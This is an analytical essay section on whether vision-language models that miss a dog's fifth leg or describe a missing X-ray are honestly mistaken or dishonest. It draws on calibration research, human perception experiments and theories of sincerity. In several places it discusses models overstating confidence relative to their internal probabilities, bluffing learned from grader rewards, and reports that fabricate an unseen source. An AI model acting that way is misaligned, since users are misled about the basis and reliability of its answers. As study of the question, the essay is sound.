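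Some groups are much easier to specify, such as questions in a particular language. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that models trained mainly for English, such as LLaMA3, stay calibrated only in English. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies multicalibration to language models with groups such as the topic of a question. If medicine is one of the topics, the predicted reliability has to be right on average across medical questions. But if one medical question in a hundred is missing its scan, that average can hide the failures, as it did with the thousand dogs. Developers would have to make "questions with a missing image" a separate group, which is feasible because ordinary software can detect whether a file arrived.

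Even if the model were calibrated within that group, its answers could still mislead readers about what they are based on. Suppose 40% of such patients have pneumonia, and the model writes "the X-ray suggests pneumonia, with 40% confidence". The number is right, but the sentence implies that the model examined an X-ray.

### Wrong weight and wrong confidence

People use "miscalibrated" both for giving evidence the wrong weight and for stating the wrong confidence in a conclusion. In the dog example, suppose that four legs are 10,000 times likelier than five before the picture arrives, and that the visual reading favours five by 1,000,000 to 1. Five is then the better answer, by 100 to 1. A model that underweights the picture might treat the reading as favouring five by only 1,000 to 1. It would then conclude that four is likelier by 10 to 1 and answer "four, 91% sure". The model reports its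 confidence accurately, but its conclusion is wrong because it gave the picture too little weight.

Now suppose the reading favours five by only 5,000 to 1, and the model weighs it correctly. Four is still more likely, by 2 to 1, so "four" is the best answer and the right confidence is 67%. If the model answers "four" with 99% confidence, its only error is that its confidence is too high.

The faults need different remedies. Temperature scaling, a standard correction, divides a model's internal scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. This makes the probabilities more or less extreme but never changes which answer is most probable. It could bring the overstated 99% down to 67%. It could also lower the underweighting model's confidence in "four", but the model would still answer "four" until something made it rely more on the picture.

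*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, found that models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on average. The excess was larger on hard tasks, and on the easiest ones the models were underconfident. A model could be overconfident about hard questions because it weighs evidence badly or because it states too confidently the conclusions it reached well. Finding out whether models underweight pictures therefore requires experiments that vary the picture and the model's expectation separately.

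*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compares models' stated confidence with confidence derived from the probabilities they assigned to their answers. The calibration error, roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence and 0.03 to 0.11 for probability-based confidence. The comparison favors the probability-based measure because the researchers had first adjusted it to match observed accuracy. The result still suggests that models contain better information about their own reliability than their stated confidence conveys.

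This is a problem for anyone who wants to explain such answers without reference to honesty. If a model's internal probabilities make "four" 67% likely and its answer states 99%, the model has misreported its internal estimate rather than misjudged how likely the answer is. Kalai and colleagues compare such answers to a student's bluffing in a written exam, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that most evaluations encourage "guessing rather than honesty about uncertainty". Explaining overconfidence as learned bluffing therefore brings back part of the charge of dishonesty. The miscalibration view fits best when the model's stated confidence matches its internal probabilities and those probabilities are wrong.

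## The view that such answers are honest mistakes, as in human perception

A person who glances at a picture of a five-legged dog and says it has four legs is mistaken, but few people would call that a lie. Some people think a model that gives the same answer has also made an honest mistake. Their argument assumes that people who make such errors believe what they say, and that a model's errors resemble human ones in the respects that excuse them. The first claim is easier to check because psychologists have studied these human errors since the 1940s.

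### Trick playing cards

In the classic experiment, reported in *On the Perception of Incongruity* (1949), Bruner and Postman showed each of 28 students five playing cards through a tachistoscope, a device that displays a picture for a brief, controlled time. One to four of the cards were trick cards with the colour and suit reversed, such as a black three of hearts or a red six of spades. Each card appeared three times for 10 milliseconds, then three times for 30, and so on up to a full second, until the student had named it correctly twice in a row. After every flash the student reported everything they saw or thought they saw.

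Students needed an average of 28 milliseconds to recognise normal cards and 114 to recognise trick cards. They had recognised every normal card by 350 milliseconds, but still couldn't recognise about a tenth of the trick cards at a full second. They were much faster once they had seen other trick cards. They needed 360 milliseconds for a trick card that came first, 420 for one that followed only normal cards, 230 after one earlier trick card and 84 after two or three. This breakdown is hard to reconcile with the overall average of 114. Practice with normal cards didn't help, so the improvement probably came from learning that trick cards existed, although the design doesn't fully separate that from the effect of practice.

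Bruner and Postman sorted the students' reactions into four kinds. In "dominance" reactions, which are prior overrides in people, the student reported a normal card, often with considerable assurance. Of the 28 students, 27 had such reactions. Students shown a red six of spades said "six of spades" or "six of hearts", keeping either the shape or the colour and adjusting the other to fit. One student called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row.

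In "compromise" reactions, students described something between the actual card and the one they expected, calling red spades purple, brown or black in red light. In "disruption", which affected 16 students, they could not make out what the card was, and one was no longer sure what a spade looked like. Students who did recognize the card sometimes did so abruptly: "Good Lord, what have I been saying? That's a red six of spades."

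That outburst is good evidence of sincerity, since people aren't surprised to discover what they already believed. The compromise reactions are even better evidence, because a student who was filling in the answer from general knowledge of playing cards would have said red or black, and had no reason to invent a purple spade. Poor paint probably doesn't fully explain the odd colours. Bruner and Postman had painted both the normal red cards and the red trick cards by hand, and couldn't match the usual red on either, but only 15% of students gave compromise answers to the normal red cards, against 50% for the red trick cards.

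Their interpretation, that people resist the unexpected for as long as they can, is less secure than their observations. FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in an online register of replications, lists one replication, by Horner and Tung in 2011, whose mixed results didn't support resistance. This may help the case for honest mistakes, because "resistance" sounds like a motive for not seeing something, while an honest mistake only requires that the students believed their own reports.

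### Offices, X-rays and fingerprints

Expectation can also make people remember things that were never there. William Brewer and James Treyens (1981) left people for about half a minute in a room furnished as a graduate student's office, then asked them in another room to write down what they had seen. The office contained no books, but nine of the thirty people who gave written lists included them. Lampinen, Copeland and Neuschatz (2001), in *Recollections of things schematic*, used a similar office and asked people whether they remembered seeing each object or merely knew that it had been there. They found that false claims to remember could become much more common. Someone who claims to remember seeing a book thinks they have done more than infer that it was there because offices usually have books.

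Experts also miss conspicuous things they aren't looking for. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small white growths that may be cancerous. In the last case they inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 83% of the radiologists did not see it. Eye tracking showed that most of those who missed it had looked straight at it. In BWH Clinical & Research News (2022), Wolfe says that nothing was "wrong" with them and that they had the same "normal blindness" as everyone else. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, hid a gorilla in a fingerprint, and professional analysts missed the large version more often than novices did. They think this probably reflects skill, because experts have learned to filter out what doesn't matter to the task.

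The gorilla parallels the five-legged dog less closely than it seems to, because nobody had asked the radiologists about gorillas and their error was to leave something out. The user who shows a model the dog asks specifically about its legs. A closer parallel to the radiologists' error would be a model that correctly names the dog's breed but doesn't mention the extra leg, and it would be odd to call that dishonest.

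Fingerprint examiners, by contrast, answer a direct question about prints that stay in front of them. *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) tested five examiners with an average of 17 years' experience. A colleague gave each of them a pair of prints that the same examiner had declared a match in a real case about five years earlier, but described it as the pair that the FBI had wrongly matched in its hunt for the Madrid train bomber. Two other examiners, who knew nothing of the study, had confirmed that all the pairs matched. The participants had agreed months before to be tested at an unannounced time, so they took this for ordinary work. They had unlimited time and their usual equipment, and the colleague told them to ignore the background story. Three called the prints a definite non-match, one said there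 was too little information to decide, and one again declared a match.

Dror and colleagues explicitly attribute the reversals to the limits of human cognition, not to carelessness or personal fault. The study had only five examiners and no comparison group that saw its old prints again without the story, so it is hard to say how many would have changed their minds anyway. In earlier laboratory work by the same group, an emotional context swayed students only when the prints were unclear. *Testing potential contextual bias effects during verification stage* (2009) later found that context affected both laypeople and specialists. The effect was weaker in the specialists, who were biased towards caution about declaring a match.

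The Madrid story was also evidence. If it was true, the prints almost certainly didn't match, and a detective who wanted to know whether they matched should have taken it into account. But the examiners' job was to say what the prints showed. Similarly, a model that answers "four" may be giving a good answer about dogs in general when the question was about a picture. Dror's examiners answered the broader question despite being told not to, and nothing suggests that they knew they were doing it.

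### Tones that nobody played

None of these experiments closely resembles the missing X-ray, because every participant had something to look at. In *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*, Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017) came closer by getting people to report tones that nobody had played. The method goes back to work by Ellson in the 1940s, according to *Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations*.

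Participants watched a checkerboard appear on a screen and listened for a faint tone in noise. In the early trials the tone usually came with the checkerboard and was just loud enough for each participant to detect, so they learned to expect it. Over 12 blocks of 30 trials, the tone was more and more often absent or too quiet to hear reliably. On each trial, according to *Computerized Assessment of Psychosis Risk*, participants pressed a button to report whether they had heard a tone, and held it down longer the more confident they were. Reporting a tone when none had played counted as a conditioned hallucination.

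The 59 participants formed four groups. Fifteen had a psychotic illness and heard voices, 14 had a similar illness but heard none, 15 heard voices daily without any diagnosed illness, and 15 had neither voices nor illness. All four groups reported some tones that weren't there. People who heard voices in daily life reported these tones more often, whether or not they were ill, and with more confidence. Powers and colleagues also scanned the participants' brains. Regions that normally respond to tones were more active when people reported a tone that wasn't there than when they correctly reported silence.

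The checkerboard corresponds to the user's question about the missing scan. Both have usually come with an input in the past, and both can lead to a report of that input when it is absent. If the people in this experiment really heard tones, their reports were sincere, even if there was little or no sound to support them.

### Errors as the price of good inference

Hermann von Helmholtz's theory of perception helps explain why people make these honest errors so readily. In the nineteenth century, he proposed that perception depends on unconscious inference. *Helmholtz's Physiological Psychology* explains that he thought experiments could investigate this inference. On his view, we perceive our best guess about the world, based on our senses and past experience. Even the best possible method will sometimes produce a wrong guess.

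Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, turned this idea into a calculation for moving patterns. They assumed that the eye's measurements are noisy and that slow motion is more common than fast motion. They described both with bell curves. The noise has a standard deviation of σ, and velocities spread around zero with a standard deviation of σₚ. For a pattern that moves along a single line, their equation implies that, on average:

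estimated speed = true speed × S / (S + σ²/σₚ²)

S measures how sharply brightness varies across the pattern, and it rises with the square of the contrast. Suppose σ²/σₚ² is 1. If a high-contrast pattern has an S of 9, the estimate is 9/10 of the true speed. At a third of that contrast, S is 1 and the estimate is half the true speed. People do see low-contrast patterns as moving more slowly than high-contrast ones, which may be why drivers speed up in fog.

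The same two assumptions explain stranger illusions. A thin rhombus that moves sideways appears to drift diagonally when it is faint, but a fat one doesn't, and the calculation predicts both. Weiss and colleagues set one number by hand for each experiment, the ratio of σ to σₚ. Its value didn't change the general pattern of the predictions. They acknowledge that they had no direct evidence for the preference for slow motion, and that their simple version gets some of the quantities wrong. Geisler, in a commentary on the paper, thought the illusions might be what to expect from a rational perceptual system.

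Such a system would have these illusions because the prior that causes them also lowers its average error. Suppose that true velocities and measurement noise each have a variance of 1. Taking every measurement at face value gives an average squared error of 1. Halving every measurement reduces that to 0.5, because it removes more error from noise than it adds from bias. Fast patterns will look too slow, but ignoring the prior to correct this would increase the average error across the whole range of patterns.

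Experiments on such errors can hide this benefit. Steyvers and Hemmer (2012) point out that studies of false memory typically remove the most expected item, such as the books from an office, which makes prior knowledge look mostly harmful. In an ordinary office, someone who assumes there were books will usually be right. Researchers who make pictures of five-legged dogs likewise choose cases where the expectation fails. The errors still matter, but they don't show that a model would do better without expectations.

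However, this excuse holds only when the evidence is weak. In the same formula, the expectation matters less as S grows, and at an S of 999 the estimate is within 0.1% of the true speed. People can easily see the extra leg in Vo and colleagues' pictures, so good inference would produce the answer "four" only if the model's visual reading was much weaker than a person's would be. That is possible, since an image encoder may preserve the look of a dog better than the number of its legs. If the reading was strong, the model weighed it badly, and the comparison with an optimal observer doesn't excuse the answer.

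### Seeing, judging and saying

An expectation could change how a card looks to someone, or it could leave the look unchanged and affect only their judgement of which card it was. They could also judge correctly but report something else, perhaps because they thought the experimenter wanted it. Sincerity is in doubt only in this last case, where the report departs from the judgement, though people often discuss all three together.

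In *Cognition does not affect perception*, Firestone and Scholl (2016) argue that psychologists have been far too quick to conclude that beliefs and desires change how things look. They dispute claims such as those summarised in Discover's *Cognition and perception are separate after all*, that a heavy backpack makes a hill look steeper and sadness makes things look darker. Someone carrying a backpack might give a steeper estimate because they judge that the hill will be hard to climb, or because they have guessed the purpose of the experiment and go along with it, even if the hill looks the same to them as before. Firestone and Scholl contend that a few such pitfalls affect dozens of studies, and they offer a checklist for avoiding them.

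*Cognition does not affect perception* opposed a widespread view. Firestone's *Précis of "Cognition does not affect perception"* (2019) quotes the philosopher Andy Clark's claim that the lines between perception and cognition become "fuzzy, perhaps even vanishing". The original paper appeared with 34 commentaries. Some critics restated the evidence for particular effects of cognition on perception. Others argued that attention, and the influence of one sense on another, already show that vision is not completely isolated from the rest of the mind.

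The case for honest mistakes can hold whether expectations change what people see or only how they judge it. If Firestone and Scholl are right, the student with the red six of spades may have seen it much as it was and misjudged it, but the student still believes that misjudgement. Their thesis also allows for expectations within the visual system itself, which could include a preference for slow motion. Evidence that people had reported something they didn't believe would damage the case. Dror's study can't rule out that the examiners thought the prints matched but were reluctant to repeat what they took to be the FBI's famous mistake.

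### What signal detection can and cannot separate

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two situations apart from how willing they are to say "yes". In a listening task, a hit is a "yes" when there is a tone, and a false alarm is a "yes" when there isn't. Suppose one listener says "yes" on 90 of 100 trials with a tone and 50 of 100 trials without one, while another says "yes" on 98 and 80. The second listener seems far more prone to hearing tones that aren't there.

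The theory assumes that every trial produces some amount of internal evidence for a tone. The amount varies randomly in a bell curve, and a real tone shifts the whole curve upwards. The listener says "yes" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Two numbers then summarise the results:

sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Half the area under the curve lies below its centre, so z(0.50) is 0, and 90% lies below a point 1.28 standard deviations above it, so z(0.90) is 1.28. Sensitivity is therefore the distance between the two curves. The criterion is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between them, and it is negative for someone who says "yes" readily.

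| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listener with 50 false alarms | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| Listener with 80 false alarms | 0.98 | 0.80 | 1.21 | −1.45 |

The two listeners tell tones from silence almost equally well. What differs is how much evidence they require before they say "yes", and an expectation ought to change that. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the threshold that produces the fewest errors satisfies:

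c × d′ = ln(probability of no tone / probability of a tone)

The best criterion for the first listener is then −0.64 if tones occur on about 69% of trials, and the best criterion for the other listener is −1.45 if they occur on about 85%. Someone who had learned to expect tones that often would be right to answer this way, and would make many false reports after the tones stopped.

We can apply the same measures to the dog pictures by counting "five" as the "yes" answer. Suppose a model answers "five" for half of the five-legged dogs, roughly the rate Alzahrani and colleagues found, and for 1% of ordinary ones. Its sensitivity is 2.33, nearly twice that of the listeners, but its criterion is 1.16, a strong bias against answering "five". That bias would be optimal if ordinary dogs outnumbered five-legged ones by about 15 to 1. So a model could miss half of the extra legs even though it distinguishes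 the two kinds of picture fairly well.

Sensitivity and the criterion don't cleanly separate what people perceive from what they say. Suppose an expectation makes every trial sound slightly more like a tone, whether or not there is one. Both curves move up by the same amount while the threshold stays where it was. Hits and false alarms both increase, and the calculated criterion falls, exactly as it would if the listener had merely become readier to say "yes". Powers and colleagues make the same point about their own results. The people who heard voices had lower sensitivity and a lower criterion, but signal detection theory alone couldn't show whether they misheard or misjudged.

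To find out, they fitted a model with separate parts for perceiving and responding. The perceptual part includes a weight that is 1 when the expectation and the sound count equally, and above 1 when the expectation counts for more. This weight was higher in people who heard voices, while the settings of the response part did not differ between groups. Together with the brain scans, this suggests the participants had really heard something. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the division between perceiving and responding is built into the model, and activity in tone-responsive regions might also accompany vivid imagining.

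Other researchers interpret the expectation differently. *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* presents the strong-priors account but notes that it has rivals. *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* mentions studies in which people prone to hallucinations seemed to have a general expectation of hearing speech in noise, and were not especially sensitive to expectations the experimenters had taught them. These alternatives give no reason to doubt that the participants were sincere.

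### Sincere but unreasonable

The philosopher Susanna Siegel accepts that people can sincerely report an experience that their beliefs have distorted, but she argues that they can still be criticized. One of her examples, developed in *The Rationality of Perception* (2017), is Jill, who believes without good reason that Jack is angry with her. When they meet, her belief makes his neutral face look angry to her. She takes this as confirmation and becomes surer. Jill is telling the truth about how Jack looks to her, but Siegel argues that the experience itself is unreasonable. It inherits the faults of the belief that produced it, and so can't support that belief as an ordinary experience would.

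Suppose the odds are the same as in the dog example. Jill's suspicion amounts to odds of 4 to 1 that Jack is angry, and she thinks an angry look is five times more likely if he is. She concludes that the odds are now 20 to 1. But she saw an angry look because she already suspected he was angry, so she has counted her suspicion twice. His face was in fact neutral, which should have made her less sure, if anything.

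Jill is perhaps not to blame for trusting her eyes, because she has no better evidence. She can't compare Jack's face with how it would have looked if she had been in a better mood, so it seems harsh to call her unreasonable. But her conclusion still lacks good support. A juror who trusts a convincing but false witness is also blameless, yet the verdict rests on bad evidence.

Siegel's objection applies only partly to the dog example, because Jill's belief was groundless, while the expectation that dogs have four legs is very well founded. But that expectation can still be counted twice. The person asking how many legs this dog has already knows that dogs usually have four, and may be asking because this one looked odd. If the model's "four" came mostly from its expectation, the person will mistake their own assumption for an independent observation. The model's answer may be sincere and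 still deserve much less weight than the person will give it.

### How far the comparison extends to models

People can evidently register evidence against an answer and still give that answer sincerely. Six of Bruner and Postman's students complained that the symbols on a trick card were the wrong way round while they were still misnaming it. This was a real clue, because hearts and spades point in opposite directions, yet two of the six never identified their cards. Most of the radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked directly at it. These cases weaken one argument for calling models dishonest. If researchers find the correct number of legs somewhere in a model's internal activity, that alone won't prove that the model believed it.

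Other parts of the comparison are less favourable to models, because none of these experiments shows an expectation overriding a clear picture that stays in view while someone answers a direct question about it. The cards disappeared within a second, participants recalled the office from memory, and the tones were faint or absent. The radiologists were looking for something else, and fingerprints from crime scenes are often smudged or incomplete. Most people with a clear picture of a five-legged dog and time to count would presumably say five. A model that says "four" resembles the people in these experiments only if it sees the picture about as poorly as a person who only glimpses it.

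We also have reasons to trust that the people in these experiments were sincere, but those reasons don't apply to models. The students had nothing obvious to gain from calling a red spade black, and some were astonished when they learned of their mistake. A model's answers come from training that may have rewarded whatever a grader found convincing, and OpenAI suspects that deceptive answers in general arise this way. The same "four" could therefore come from misperception or from a learned habit of giving plausible answers, and we can't tell which from its similarity to human error.

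The missing X-ray is the hardest case to excuse in this way. In Powers's experiment, an absent tone was hard to tell from a faint one, and the participants had at least listened for it. A doctor who opened an empty envelope would notice that the X-ray was missing. The closest human parallel is probably Anton syndrome, a rare condition in which people blinded by brain damage deny that they are blind and describe surroundings they cannot see. Doctors don't regard these patients as liars, but that is because the patients can't notice the loss, not because good perception normally leads people to describe rooms they can't see. It is harder to make that excuse for a model that, at other times, reports that no image came through.

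## What sincere assertion requires, and whether a model can meet it

People who call the answer "four" an honest mistake usually take honesty to mean saying what one believes, while those who call it dishonest usually expect more, such as having grounds for the answer or not misleading anyone about where it came from. Philosophers disagree about what honesty requires even of human speakers. Models are a harder case because it isn't obvious that they assert anything.

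### Saying what one believes

To assert something is to claim that it holds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* (2007). Asserting is a speech act, like promising or thanking, and in 1969 the philosopher John Searle paired each kind of speech act with a state of mind that it expresses. A promise expresses an intention, thanks express gratitude, and an assertion expresses a belief. On the resulting account of sincerity, an assertion is sincere if and only if the speaker believes it. Eriksson's *Straight talk* (2009) calls this the orthodox account among philosophers.

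On this account, the answer "four" is sincere if the model believes that the dog has four legs, even if its reasons are poor. The X-ray report is sincere if the model believes that it has an X-ray showing a shadow. The same report would be insincere if the model knew the upload had failed.

Searle's condition can misclassify speakers who are wrong about their own minds. Eriksson imagines Michael, who thinks he likes cherries but doesn't. Asked about them, he says "Cherries, yummy." He lacks the attitude he expresses, so he is insincere by Searle's condition, although he is trying to describe himself accurately. Sara thinks she dislikes vanilla ice cream, but tells guards she loves it so they will let her into a factory she wants to shut down. She actually likes it, so she counts as sincere under Searle's condition even though she is trying to deceive them.

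D. H. Mellor answered that sincere speakers say what they believe they believe. Michael Ridge (2006) went further, because speakers can also be wrong about what their words express. Eriksson gives the example of Elvis, who says "sorry" out of shame because he thinks the word expresses shame rather than regret. For Ridge, a speech act is sincere if the speaker believes he is in the state of mind he believes it expresses. Timothy Chan and Guy Kahane (2011) also argued that counterexamples make the simple belief condition untenable.

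These accounts can conflict over a single answer from a model. Suppose a model says the dog in the picture has four legs, but says five when the user asks how many boots to buy for it. Some internal state seems to register the fifth leg and guide part of the model's behaviour. If that state counts as a belief, "four" is insincere by Searle's condition. But if the model also says, whenever asked, that it believes the dog has four legs, and it has no better access to its own state, then it resembles Michael, and Mellor and Ridge would call it sincere.

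Andreas Stokke instead counts an utterance as insincere if it communicates something that doesn't correspond to the speaker's conscious attitudes, so an unconscious "five" wouldn't make "four" insincere. This is hard to apply to models, since nobody knows whether they have conscious attitudes. If they have none, nothing they communicate can correspond to one, and even the correct answer "five" would count as insincere. The definition makes more sense if it covers only speakers who have conscious attitudes. Unnsteinsson, in *How to Express Implicit Attitudes*, argues that implicit or unconscious states can also determine whether an utterance is sincere. If he is right, the boots are relevant to whether "four" was sincere.

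Sincerity may also come in degrees. Marsili's *Lying and Insincerity* (2025) discusses how insincerity can vary when the speaker is uncertain. A model that considers four legs 67% likely and answers "four" without qualification gives the answer it considers more likely, but it conveys more confidence than it has. Its answer seems less than fully sincere, but not a lie.

### Having grounds for what one says

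Bernard Williams, in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), divides truthfulness into two virtues: sincerity, which is saying what one believes, and accuracy, which is taking the trouble to get one's beliefs right. Someone who blurts out every passing opinion may be very sincere but take little care to be accurate. Williams thinks sincerity at its most basic is just a lack of inhibition, while insincere speakers have to adjust what they say and so need a motive.

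In Williams's terms, a model is sincere if it believes its answer about the dog, but it may still lack Accuracy. He has a person's effort in mind, though, and a model that produces "four" in a single pass hasn't decided how hard to look. A model that can zoom in on part of a picture, and doesn't, is closer to a person who doesn't make the effort. Accuracy is easier to apply to the scan, because checking whether an image arrived is about the least care anyone reporting on it could take.

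Paul Grice included a similar demand in his rules for cooperative conversation. *What Might Machines Mean?* (Green and Michel, 2022) quotes one of these rules as "Do not say what you believe to be false". Grice added that speakers shouldn't say things for which they lack adequate evidence. People who repeat a rumour they believe follow the first rule but break the second.

How much evidence is adequate depends on what the listener asked. The evidence that dogs have four legs amply supports an answer to a child's question about dogs, but it is much weaker support for an answer about a particular picture, especially an odd-looking one. If the model's visual processing detected the fifth leg, the model had evidence against "four", and giving that answer broke Grice's rule. If it detected nothing useful, one could argue that general knowledge was the best evidence the model had, though its answer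 should then have made that clear. With no X-ray, there is no evidence for a sentence that begins "The X-ray shows", even if the patient's symptoms are good evidence of pneumonia.

Timothy Williamson defends the stricter rule that one should assert only what one knows. One of his arguments concerns lotteries. Suppose a friend tells you that your ticket has lost. You throw it away, and later learn that your friend hadn't seen the result and was going by the odds of a million to one. You would have reason to complain even if the ticket really had lost. Williamson explains this by saying that your friend didn't know the ticket had lost, although the odds made it almost certain.

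A model that says "four" for an ordinary dog without using the picture is in much the same position as the friend. The answer is true and very probable, but only the odds support it. The comparison isn't perfect, because people do claim to know some things about animals they have never examined, such as that a neighbour's dog has a heart. It is hard to say whether an expectation as strong as "dogs have four legs" can amount to knowledge of a particular dog. A model that says "four" for the five-legged dog doesn't know the answer in any case, because nobody can know something false.

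Someone can break this rule without being blameworthy. A person who reads the time from a normally reliable clock that stopped an hour ago asserts something they don't know, but has a good excuse because they reasonably thought they knew it. Someone who accepts Williamson's rule can therefore say that "four" was improper and still call it an honest mistake. This excuse is weaker for the scan, because a model that regularly detects missing images could have detected that this one was missing.

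The knowledge rule is also contested. Yang and Goldberg (2017), in *Assertion*, report that many authors find the arguments for it unconvincing. Eriksson suspects that it may demand too much, and suggests that speakers need only some justification. But he makes justification part of sincerity itself, at least in some cases. In his example, David has been unfaithful many times and promises his wife, yet again, that he will stop. David thinks he means it, but he has every reason to know that he will fail, and Eriksson thinks this undermines the sincerity of the promise. If David had just come back from treatment, he would have better grounds for confidence, and it would be easier to call him sincere.

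Eriksson also wants to exclude true statements that mislead. In an old story about Saint Athanasius, his persecutors row past him on a river and ask where the traitor Athanasius is. "Not far away," he replies, and rows on. He believes what he says, but he knows they will conclude that they are talking to somebody else. Eriksson therefore defines "communicative" sincerity with four conditions. The speaker must:

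- believe that they have the state of mind they think their words express;
- want the listener to recognise this from what they say;
- not want the listener to credit them with a state of mind they think they lack;
- have proper justification for expressing that state of mind.

Two of these conditions concern what the speaker wants. If a model wants nothing, it can't want to mislead anyone, but it also can't want to be understood, so it can never be communicatively sincere, even when it is right. The condition about justification is more useful here. A model that describes an X-ray it was never given fails this condition because it has no basis for its description, which also breaks Grice's rule about evidence.

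Eriksson argues that "sincerity" covers several ideas that suit different purposes, and he doesn't think his account replaces Searle's. He says Searle's version helps theorists separate speakers who have the belief they express from those who don't, but he prefers his own communicative version for praise and blame. Much of the argument about models concerns blame and trust, which favours his version. But on his version, a careless speaker who believes every word is insincere, and many people would rather call such a speaker sincere and careless.

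### What a speaker vouches for

In *Problems of Sincerity*, Moran (2005) opposes a common explanation of why sincerity matters, that it shows listeners what the speaker believes. If that were its whole value, speech would be a poor substitute for mind-reading. He quotes Plotinus, who imagined souls in heaven that see each other's thoughts and never need to talk. Moran thinks this explanation leaves out that when people tell someone something, they vouch for it, and so personally give the listener a reason to believe it. This does more than reveal a belief for the listener to assess, as a blush might reveal embarrassment.

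Not every assertion works this way. Someone guiding a class through a proof wants the students to find each step convincing by itself, and it hardly matters whether the guide believes the steps. Moran also describes a student who recites the causes of the American Civil War as the lectures presented them, although he doubts the lectures. Moran calls the answer insincere but not deceptive, since the teacher only wants to know whether the student understood the course. Eriksson thinks sincerity is hardly at issue in this case.

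A researcher who shows a model the five-legged dog resembles that teacher, because the researcher already knows the count and won't rely on the answer. A user who can't make out the picture wants the model to tell them how many legs the dog has. The wrong answer "four" could therefore be harmless in a test but a failure of trust in a conversation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Assertion*, the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker holds that "tellings" require knowledge because they aim to let the hearer know what the speaker already knows; a test answer does not have this aim.

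Moran's account also gives less importance to what researchers might find inside a model. Suppose they detect a "five" in its internal activity. They can use this as evidence about the dog, like an instrument reading, but the model hasn't told them that the dog has five legs. It told the user "four", and if it can tell anyone anything, it is answerable for that. Being answerable involves giving reasons when challenged and withdrawing the answer when the reasons fail. A model can often do something like this for the dog by going back to the picture, but the X-ray is missing, so anything it adds to support that report will be another invention.

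### "There are four legs" and "I can see four legs"

Unlike "There are four legs," the sentence "I can see four legs" is a statement about the speaker as well as the dog. It is false if the speaker worked out the number without looking, even if the dog has four legs. A breeder on the phone can honestly say that the puppy she sold yesterday has four legs, but not that she can see them. Whether a model sees anything in the ordinary sense is disputable, but a user will at least understand "I can see four legs" to mean that the count came from the picture.

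The plain statement "There are four legs" can imply "I can see four legs" without stating it. Grice called this implicature, a meaning that listeners work out by assuming that the speaker is being cooperative. If a user sends a picture of a dog and asks how many legs this dog has, a cooperative answer will come from the picture, since nobody needs a picture to ask about dogs in general. The answer doesn't carry this implication if the question is how many legs dogs have, or if both parties know that long grass hides the legs and any answer must be a guess.

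A speaker can also cancel an implicature. "There are four legs, but I'm going by what dogs usually have" is consistent, and from it the user can tell how much to rely on the answer. If the speaker instead says "I can see four legs, but I'm going by what dogs usually have", they take back what they just claimed. "The X-ray shows a shadow" states its source, as "I can see four legs" does. "This is probably pneumonia" doesn't state a source, and it suggests an X-ray only if the user thinks the model has one.

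This difference matters for the accounts of sincerity. Searle's condition covers only what a speaker asserts, so a model that believed its answer of "four" would meet it even if the model knew it had ignored the picture. Stokke's condition covers everything an utterance communicates, which can include an implication about where the answer came from. The answer can also fail Eriksson's conditions, as Athanasius's reply does, but only if the speaker wants the listener to draw the false conclusion.

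### The accounts applied to both answers

For the table, we assume for now that a model can have beliefs and make assertions. The table covers two answers: "four" for a clear picture of a five-legged dog, and "The X-ray shows a shadow on the left lung" when the model received no X-ray.

| Account | "Four", for the dog | "The X-ray shows a shadow", with no X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Searle: speakers believe what they assert | Sincere if the model believes "four" | Sincere only if the model believes it has an X-ray with a shadow |
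| Mellor and Ridge: speakers think they believe it | Sincere if the model takes itself to believe "four", whatever its other behaviour suggests | Sincere if the model takes itself to believe the report |
| Stokke: what the utterance communicates matches conscious attitudes | Sincere if the model consciously believes "four" and anything the answer implies about looking | Sincere only if the model consciously believes the report |
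| Williams: Sincerity and Accuracy | Possibly sincere; lacks Accuracy if a closer look would have given "five" | Possibly sincere; lacks Accuracy, because the model failed to check for an image |
| Grice: adequate evidence | Breaks the rule if the model picked up the fifth leg; arguable if it didn't | Breaks the rule |
| Williamson: knowledge | Breaks the rule, perhaps with a good excuse | Breaks the rule even if the patient's lung has a shadow; harder to excuse |
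| Moran: vouching | The model is answerable for a wrong count, even if it was sincere | The model is answerable for a report it cannot support |
| Eriksson: communicative sincerity | Sincere if the belief is justified and the model meets the conditions about what it wants | Not sincere, because the report has no justification |

Anyone who defends the X-ray report as sincere has to rely on a belief-based account of sincerity and show that the model believed it had an X-ray. It might have, since a model could assume an attachment from the wording of the question. But that claim is hard to maintain if the same model answers no when a user asks whether a file is attached.

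A report can break Grice's and Williamson's rules without being dishonest, because the rules describe how people ought to speak and don't define honesty. Someone who states a guess as fact breaks both rules, but we might call that person only careless. The charge of dishonesty is stronger when the speaker also misdescribes the source, as in "The X-ray shows." In the dog example, the charge requires either that the model believed "five" or that its answer implied it had counted.

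### The case that a model asserts nothing

If some ants happened to leave a trail in the sand that spelled out "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad", the sentence would be true, but the ants would not have asserted it, and it would be silly to call them honest. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, use this example to explain why many philosophers deny that chatbots assert anything. The ants don't understand the sentence or intend to say it, and the same may be true of a model.

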